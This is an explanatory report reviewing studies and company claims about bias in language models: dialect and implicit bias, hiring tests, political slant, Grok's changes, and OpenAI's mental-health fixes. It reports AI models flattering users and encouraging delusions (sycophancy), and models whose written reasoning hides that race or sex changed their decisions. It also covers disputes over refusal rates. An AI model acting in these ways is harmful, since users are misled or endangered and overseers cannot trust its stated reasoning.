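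The argument for policing claims this way is that it puts the burden of proof on the company that has the data. Magesh and colleagues had to ask three times for access to one product, while a regulator can demand the evidence behind an advertisement. This approach also needs no new law, since Texas used its ordinary statute on deceptive trade practices, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains. Companies can still sell imperfect products if they describe them honestly, so the FTC's objection to the Rytr order mostly does not apply.

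One argument against this enforcement is that settlements leave the facts unresolved. No court decided how often Pieces' software made severe errors, and the public still has no independent figure. Enforcement is also slow. Workado's disputed claim about its training data was on its website in October 2023, a year and a half before the FTC's complaint, and an AI product can change several times in that time. Companies also can't be sure what proof they need. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for reliable evidence about AI performance is still developing, though it will probably require information about how the seller trained and tested the model.

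Another risk is that sellers may make their claims vaguer. Regulators acted against Pieces and Workado over numerical claims, and a promise of "industry-leading accuracy" would have been much harder to test. Orders that require a company to disclose its accuracy, as the Texas settlement does, guard against this better than orders that only forbid unsupported claims, which a company can satisfy by publishing no figures.

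## 2024 to 2026: AI is said to be less biased than people

Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI's models can be less biased than people, a more modest claim than IntelliVision's promise of software with no bias at all. In his talk at MIT in May 2024, he acknowledged that GPT-4 was biased but said it did not have the "same psychological flaws" as people. He called humans "very biased creatures and often unaware of it", according to Eastwood, in *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)*. The student newspaper, The Tech, reported almost the same wording in *ChatMIT*.

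Altman returned to the subject in July 2025 at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago's business school asked about the fear that AI would score borrowers on patterns it should not use. Altman answered, but warned that this was "deeply outside my area of expertise", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

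- Models obey instructions to ignore something. If a user tells a model not to consider a factor, "generally speaking, it'll really be good at following that". Anyone with access to a model can test this.
- Models lack people's prejudices. Altman said that humans are "quite biased" and that AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional". This is also about the present, but testing it requires people and models to do the same task.
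- AI could reduce bias in future. He thought that AI, if "correctly built", could become "a significant debiasing force" across many industries. A biased model does not refute this, because Altman could reply that nobody had built it correctly.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

OpenAI published its own measurement between the two talks, in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). The full paper is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had six models answer the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, changing only the user's stored name. The names were typical of men or women and of four racial or ethnic groups.

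GPT-4o then graded pairs of answers on whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man, for example, would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers left out who had received which answer, because GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference harmful when they included that information.

One user had asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was called Anthony and about half the time when the user was called Ashley. The study's measure is the share of response pairs, one for each name, that fit a stereotype minus the share that reverse it. Here, about 47.5% of random pairs would give Ashley education and Anthony engineering, and 2.5% would do the opposite, for a net rate of 45%.

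Such cases occurred at an average rate of around 0.1%, though the rate reached about 1% in some areas of use with older models. Requests for stories produced the most stereotypes. Answer quality did not differ between groups.

This figure comes from OpenAI, which used one of its own models to grade others. That probably made little difference for gender. GPT-4o's ratings pointed in the same direction as the average human rating for 90% of 50 sampled pairs, and models from Anthropic and Meta did about as well. The grading was much less reliable for race. It agreed with people 74% of the time when the researchers compared answers for Black and white users, and 42% of the time for Hispanic and white users.

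The study supports a claim that ChatGPT seldom stereotypes users because of their names. It had no human comparison group, and it did not test how a model judges job applicants or borrowers, which was closer to Kashyap's question. Eloundou and colleagues point out that changing a name can't reveal bias triggered by how people write.

### The same content in two dialects

Two months before OpenAI's study, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested that in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The results were similar when they used tweets that did not match in meaning.

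The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. They never mentioned race, so any consistent difference between a tweet and its translation came from the dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

All five models associated African American English with more negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

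These percentages show that dialect alone can change a decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on one tweet. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The models responded very differently when asked directly about African Americans. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant", while its associations with the dialect were all negative.

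Human-feedback training seems to have widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For covert stereotypes it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the training.

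This is probably because raters can only mark down prejudice they notice. They will reject an answer that calls a group lazy. But a suggestion that someone become a cook looks harmless unless the rater also sees the same model suggest a professorship to someone who said the same thing in Standard English. Raters don't normally see both answers. Hofmann and colleagues add that common training sets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally.

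Later tests have confirmed the basic result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when a prompt included both versions of a tweet, as might happen when a model ranks applicants. This increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

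Naming the dialect made the ratings even worse, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models speak well of African Americans when asked directly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about the group in general, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled a particular tweet that the model could still read and judge.

The models in that retest date from 2024. A newer paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), covers ten models of varied origin and finds that they link both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative words in housing contexts. The models did not always do this with Standard Nigerian English, and in some contexts the effect reversed. Speakers of Standard Nigerian English and Pidgin share a nationality and race, so the models appear to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race.

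*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in very positive language. A classifier for hostile language would not flag such text.

### Association tests on models that pass direct questions

Tests that don't use dialect can also reveal covert bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. For instance, when a question about two people did not contain enough information for an answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

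They then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas. In their version, a model is told to write one of two labels beside each word in a list. In one response, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The score is the share of pleasant words labelled "white" plus the share of unpleasant words labelled "black", minus 1. That response scores 1, the maximum, while random labelling would average 0.

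In a second test, GPT-4 invented profiles of a young couple, Ben and Julia, and then had to decide which of them should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones.

Across eight models, each test showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations. In one result the bias was reversed, and models favoured gay candidates.

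The word test probably exaggerates how a model would treat people. It forces a choice between two labels, so a slight leaning can produce a perfect score, and "black" and "white" also have old associations as colours. The decision test is better evidence because it uses names and ordinary situations, although it also forces a choice.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025), by Sun, Mao and colleagues including Hofmann and Bai, suggests that alignment training itself contributes to bias by making models less likely to recognize that an ambiguous word such as "black" refers to race. When a model misses this, nothing prompts it to apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

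In February 2026, Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*). They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

| Average bias score (0 = none, 1 = maximum) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
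| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, models in every family still show the bias that Bai and colleagues found. With reasoning, the bias falls by about 70% in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and hardly changes in the other two families. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference, but the Anthropic figures come from one model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. Companies increasingly turn reasoning on by default, so the original results are a poor guide to how some current products behave.

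A medical version of the test gives similar scores. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average of 0.38 across models and 0.61 for race. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.22, so more capable models are not necessarily less biased.

### Hiring tests

Most hiring tests have produced a different result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 6,000 real job advertisements and pairs of invented candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The models saw one candidate at a time and decided whether to offer a telephone interview.

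GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either test.

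Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much such results depend on the prompt. They gave models four different instructions not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, these kept racial and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. When the details described Meta, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

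Marks works at Anthropic, so the study is only partly independent, but it does not spare Anthropic's model.

Altman's claim about instructions therefore holds for simple prompts but fails for more realistic ones. This matters for the banks he was addressing, whose prompts would be detailed, but the study did not test lending in its realistic settings.

The pattern was also hard to predict. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed the gap with Meta's details, but it came back when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't help detect the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, without mentioning either in its reasoning.

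### Why the direction differs

| Test | Clue to race or sex | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Match a speaker to jobs | Speakers of Standard American English |
| Bai and colleagues | Names | Assign two people to two roles | White and male candidates, for the higher-status role |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Names | Accept or reject one candidate | White and male candidates |
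| Gao and colleagues, later models | Names | Accept or reject one candidate | Black and female candidates, or neither group |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Accept or reject one candidate, with company details | Black and female candidates |

Measured bias depends partly on the task. An early version of Bai's paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), found that asking a model to choose between two people reveals covert bias better than asking it to judge one person. A model that judges candidates separately can accept both, but a model that must give one person the executive job and the other the secretarial job can't treat them equally within a single answer, and a stereotype can influence who gets which job.

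Training is probably another cause. Rejecting a résumé because of a typically Black name is a textbook case of discrimination, so companies have good reason to train against it, and they may have overcorrected. Gao and colleagues suggest something like this but did not test it. Few developers would think to train against prejudice triggered by dialect such as "I be so happy". Karvonen and Marks checked a simpler explanation, that Meta's references to people "from all backgrounds" had prompted the models to favour minorities. They deleted all such phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

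*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that an earlier test, JobFair, found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry tested, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. Both tests involved hiring, so differences in the résumés, prompts or model versions must have reversed the result. A single hiring test is therefore weak evidence of which group a model will favour in another company's software.

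### The comparison with people

Economists measure human hiring bias by sending employers invented applications that differ only in the name. Gao and colleagues summarise two well-known experiments. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that white names drew 50% more callbacks than Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

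These experiments record what employers do, so they are much better evidence than recruiters' stated views. But they measure the whole company's response, including any screening software, rather than a particular person's prejudice.

By this measure, GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the employers' 1.6. The gap was smaller than the employers' for 11 of the 13 later models, whichever group it favoured. This is the best support for Altman's view in any of the hiring tests. The gaps of 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found would make the models more biased than employers, though those gaps favour the groups that human employers have tended to reject.

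Comparing bias in percentage points can also mislead. If employers call back 6% of Black applicants and 9% of white ones, white applicants are 50% more likely to get a callback. If a model accepts 80% of Black applicants and 83% of white ones, the gap is still 3 points, but white applicants are only about 4% more likely to be accepted. A fair comparison would need people and models to accept a similar share of candidates.

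A comparison of bias in AI and people would also need both to see the same applications. Gao and colleagues used the 2022 experiment's method, but with different applications and conditions. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little average discrimination against minorities by a model. The paper explains how to run the same experiment on human recruiters, but only proposes it.

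Hofmann and colleagues do compare models with people, and report that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the people had chosen adjectives for African Americans as a named group, in studies that began in 1933, while the models had judged speakers of a dialect from tweets. People who read the same tweets might also have judged the speakers harshly.

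The closer comparison is between people and models that were both asked about African Americans by name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described them more positively than people did in any of the studies, the latest of which was from 2012. For overt bias, this supports Altman's claim, although a model that has learned to give acceptable answers may be no more revealing than a person who does the same in a survey.

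*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) did give people and models the same kind of choice, but it tested a different bias. Both chose between items, such as products, that a person or a language model had described. The models preferred the AI-written descriptions more often than people did. Better writing alone would explain this only if people are worse than models at recognising it. If the same preference appears in hiring, it would harm applicants who write their own letters, and it is not a flaw that models inherited from recruiters.

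Models also share some human biases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of the models given further training, favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders.

Prejudice does not require emotion, though Altman is presumably right that models have none. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view among psychologists that people's implicit biases come largely from noticing which things occur together. A language model learns from the same kind of pattern in text. If this view is correct, a model can pick up a prejudice much as a person does.

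### Whether AI can be built to reduce bias

The evidence for Altman's conditional claim is more encouraging. Karvonen and Marks found a way to reduce bias inside a model without using instructions. A model represents the text of a résumé as long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers compared these numbers for Black and white people, and for men and women, to find the pattern that separated each pair of groups. They then set that pattern to the midpoint between the two groups while the model made its decision.

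In the realistic settings, the method usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But it needs access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could use it only on models that anyone can download. A bank that uses ChatGPT would depend on OpenAI to apply the method.

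This seems to conflict with *Aligned but Blind*, which attributes bias to models not being aware enough of race. Both could be right. A name on a résumé can affect the decision mainly through what it suggests about race or sex, so removing that information removes the bias. In a word test, a model has bad associations with "black" even when it reads the word as a colour, so it needs to recognise race to correct itself. A method that works for names may therefore fail elsewhere.

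Dialect bias has proved harder to fix. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give a tweet and its translation the same scores. This reduced bias on several traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared the two versions side by side.

Even a model with no measurable bias might not be a "debiasing force", because recruiters could ignore its advice or follow it only when it suited them. Testing Altman's prediction would require comparing an employer's or a bank's decisions before and after it adopted the model, and none of these studies did that.

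## 2025 and 2026: companies report that political slant is nearly gone

AI companies also face accusations that their models lean politically, usually to the left. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allows the US government to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall noted in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the order gave no guidance on measuring bias. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own measurement.

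### OpenAI's test and the figure of 0.01%

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the aim that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote roughly 500 test prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angry liberal to angry conservative. The immigration prompts, for instance, include a complaint about "racist border militarization", a neutral question about the border's role in security, and a claim that the country is being invaded.

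GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying that view, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and declining a political question without good reason. None of the five measures accuracy. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, thought the paper revealed something different from the objectivity it advertised.

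OpenAI's older models had worst scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). The company said its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, which would bring those scores down to roughly 0.07 to 0.10. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. The improvement is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because, as Brookings pointed out, OpenAI gave them no way to reproduce the test.

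OpenAI made its bolder claim after running the same grader on a sample of real conversations. It estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code, which leave little room for slant, and OpenAI itself attributed the low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 100 is about politics, the estimate would mean that fewer than 1% of political answers are slanted, but if only one in 1,000 is, the share could be nearly 10%.

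OpenAI did not publish the political share or the score at which it counted an answer as biased. Even an objective answer can score above zero, so a lower cut-off would have counted more answers as biased. The test also left out behaviour tied to web search, which chatbots often use for questions about current events.

### Anthropic grades itself and its rivals

Five weeks later, as the administration stepped up what Fortune (2025) described as its campaign against "woke AI", Anthropic released a different kind of test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as one favouring Democratic health policy and one favouring Republican health policy. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs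 on 150 topics through six models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic used its own product to grade its competitors, but two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

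The conditions were less equal, because Claude ran with its system prompt and GPT-5 ran without one. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation, and Anthropic had recently added to Claude's a request for the behaviour that the test rewards. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so they may account for some of Claude's lead of five or six points over GPT-5.

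Llama 4's deficit is probably too large to be explained that way, but it depends partly on what counts as bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

### What Musk and Meta said about Grok and Llama 4

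Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has insisted that Grok is built to be "politically neutral" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). He gave no figure that an outsider could check.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Meta claimed that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said, according to interest.co.nz, that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, though these comparisons don't show the actual rate.

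Anthropic later measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4 Maverick, the highest of the six models it tested. This doesn't prove Meta wrong, because Anthropic is a competitor and used different prompts, but the low rate Meta reported did not carry over to another company's questions. Fewer refusals also may not be an improvement. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI said that refusals are an important part of making a model usable.

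### What 10,000 Americans thought

Hall, his Stanford colleague Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, and had people grade the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, comparing the answers with one another without knowing which model had written which.

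*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, four times as much as Google's, which came closest to neutral. They rated xAI's models the second most slanted, so Meta's assurance that Llama 4 leaned no more often than xAI's Grok was weaker than it may have sounded.

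The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often and gave arguments from both sides. People found them less biased and of higher quality, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Some of the slant was therefore default behavior that a company could change with one instruction.

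The study came out in May 2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't refute what OpenAI and Anthropic said about those models that autumn. It also measures users' impressions, and Hall accepts that an answer can be accurate without seeming neutral, or the reverse. The three researchers told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

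### Grok's answers from May to July 2025

The New York Times tested whether Musk's interventions changed Grok. xAI had altered Grok's system prompt several times, and reporters recreated older versions of Grok by running the old prompts through the developer interface. They asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's 16 May version declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on the subject and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok answered in July that the left was associated with more violent incidents, after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect".

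By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single average would have hidden much of this movement. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* also reports a sharp swing to the left just after Grok's antisemitic posts that month, and says xAI reversed the swing within days.

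The Times also tried a version for businesses, which runs without these instructions and gave much more neutral answers. Musk's description was therefore more accurate for that version than for the chatbot on his social network, X.

### ChatGPT in real users' accounts

Most outside tests send questions through the developer interface, which gives the model no information about the person asking. In the most realistic test of 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November midterm elections, the participants' own accounts were used to ask ChatGPT each question four times, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats)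 to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on that scale. Few readers would notice so small a shift, but some individual shifts were large. One Michigan Democrat got an answer rated 0 with memory off and, with memory on, an answer rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. The raters found only 2 such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and they show how memory changes ChatGPT's slant, not how far it leans overall.

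A test from the previous month seems to contradict this. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

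These percentages leave out refusals. 林承志 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?") that GPT declined 313 of 1,437 requests and Grok declined 375. With refusals included, GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time, which is still extremely lopsided. But the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Princeton audit supports OpenAI on that point. GPT appears to have a strong preference that it shows when a developer insists on an answer but almost never states to users.

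### Why tests rank the same companies differently

The table compares five tests of models from three companies. The model versions differ from row to row, but that alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

| Test | What it measures | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Slant that readers perceive | Most left-leaning | Closest to neutral | Second most left-leaning |
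| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal help for both sides | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| Brookings, 2025 | Answers to two political quizzes | Left-leaning | Refused to answer | Moved right on one, left of centre on the other |
| Washington Post, 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Convovo, 2026 | Party of the candidate chosen | 97% Democratic | Not tested | 92% Republican |

Anthropic's test measures whether a model serves both sides equally well. A model can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still favour the tax when asked for its opinion. Readers would see that opinion as slant, and a quiz that makes the model agree or disagree with fixed statements would record it too.

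Tests treat refusals differently, so the same refusal can shield a model from a finding of bias in one test and lower its score in another. Brookings repeated its instruction up to five times when a chatbot would not choose an answer. Gemini still refused, so Brookings could not place it on the political scale. OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic reports refusals as a separate fault.

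The length of the answers also matters. The Washington Post reused the questions from Westwood and colleagues but limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter sorted the answers by hand. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the newspaper, said it could not replicate this result.

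A critic's replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, got similar results with the Post's instructions. The share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. The critic then dropped questions on which one side's answer had little support even within its own party, such as whether to conquer territory for resources, and the share fell to 15.8%. But when GPT-5.5 had room to write, it usually presented both sides and still tended to favour one. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of its answers showed at least a slight preference for the left.

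### The missing neutral point

Each of these scores needs a neutral point, but Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". If neutral means the midpoint between two parties, it moves when a party changes its position, as many Republicans have on tariffs, and it differs between countries. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues. Most models ended up near the centre of Swedish politics, which is different from the American centre. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

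Giving both sides equal space also has problems. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. Some readers would call that balance, while others would say it makes a fringe idea look respectable. According to Schaul, many scholars hold that a middle position is itself political and tends to help the stronger side.

In 2023, Altman said that OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default version "as neutral as possible", but that the solution was to let users personalise it, because people disagree about what neutral means. But the Princeton audit found that when ChatGPT used what it remembered about people, Democrats and Republicans who asked the same question got answers that leaned slightly further towards their own side.

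## 2025 and 2026: fixes for ChatGPT and Grok are announced and retested

A chatbot that adapts to its users can cause more serious harm than political bias. In the summer of 2025, news reports described people whose delusions ChatGPT and other chatbots had encouraged, and a few of these cases ended in suicide. Researchers partly blamed sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them.

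On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said the company could therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and would later allow erotica for verified adults. Altman then added that OpenAI was not dropping its mental-health safeguards, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025).

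Altman claimed only to have mitigated the problem, not to have eliminated it. But he also used that claim to justify looser rules, which requires stronger evidence than simply reporting progress would.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its evidence 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, dates the fix to 3 October, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model.

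OpenAI estimated what share of users show signs of distress in a given week, and how often the old and new versions of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in a set of difficult conversations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable answers, old GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, new GPT-5 |
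|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added up. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many of these people would have been unwell without it.

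OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because even a good detector's small error rate can greatly distort a count of rare cases. Suppose 300 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all 300 but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else will flag about 700 people, or 0.07%, and more than half will be false alarms. Missed cases would push the estimate down instead.

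The last two columns come from conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to go wrong, so the new model's 8% failure rate on psychosis and mania is not its failure rate in everyday use. A program graded the answers against OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour. The company also used those guides to train the model, so a high score mainly shows that the model learned what OpenAI tried to teach it.

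OpenAI estimated that unacceptable answers in real conversations had fallen by 65% in the first two categories and by about 80% in the third. It did not give the rates themselves.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new GPT-5 and from GPT-4o, the older model in many of the news reports. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. If GPT-4o had failed half the time on psychosis, the new model would still have failed about 30% of the time. The clinicians belonged to a network that advised OpenAI, so this was a commissioned test, and they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. But their results, which are more modest than the program's, are probably a better guide to how much ChatGPT had improved since GPT-4o.

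### Steven Adler asks for proof

The day after OpenAI released these figures, The New York Times published an essay by Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in 2024. According to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, Adler doubted that the company had fixed the problem and wrote that it should "show its work" to prove that it had.

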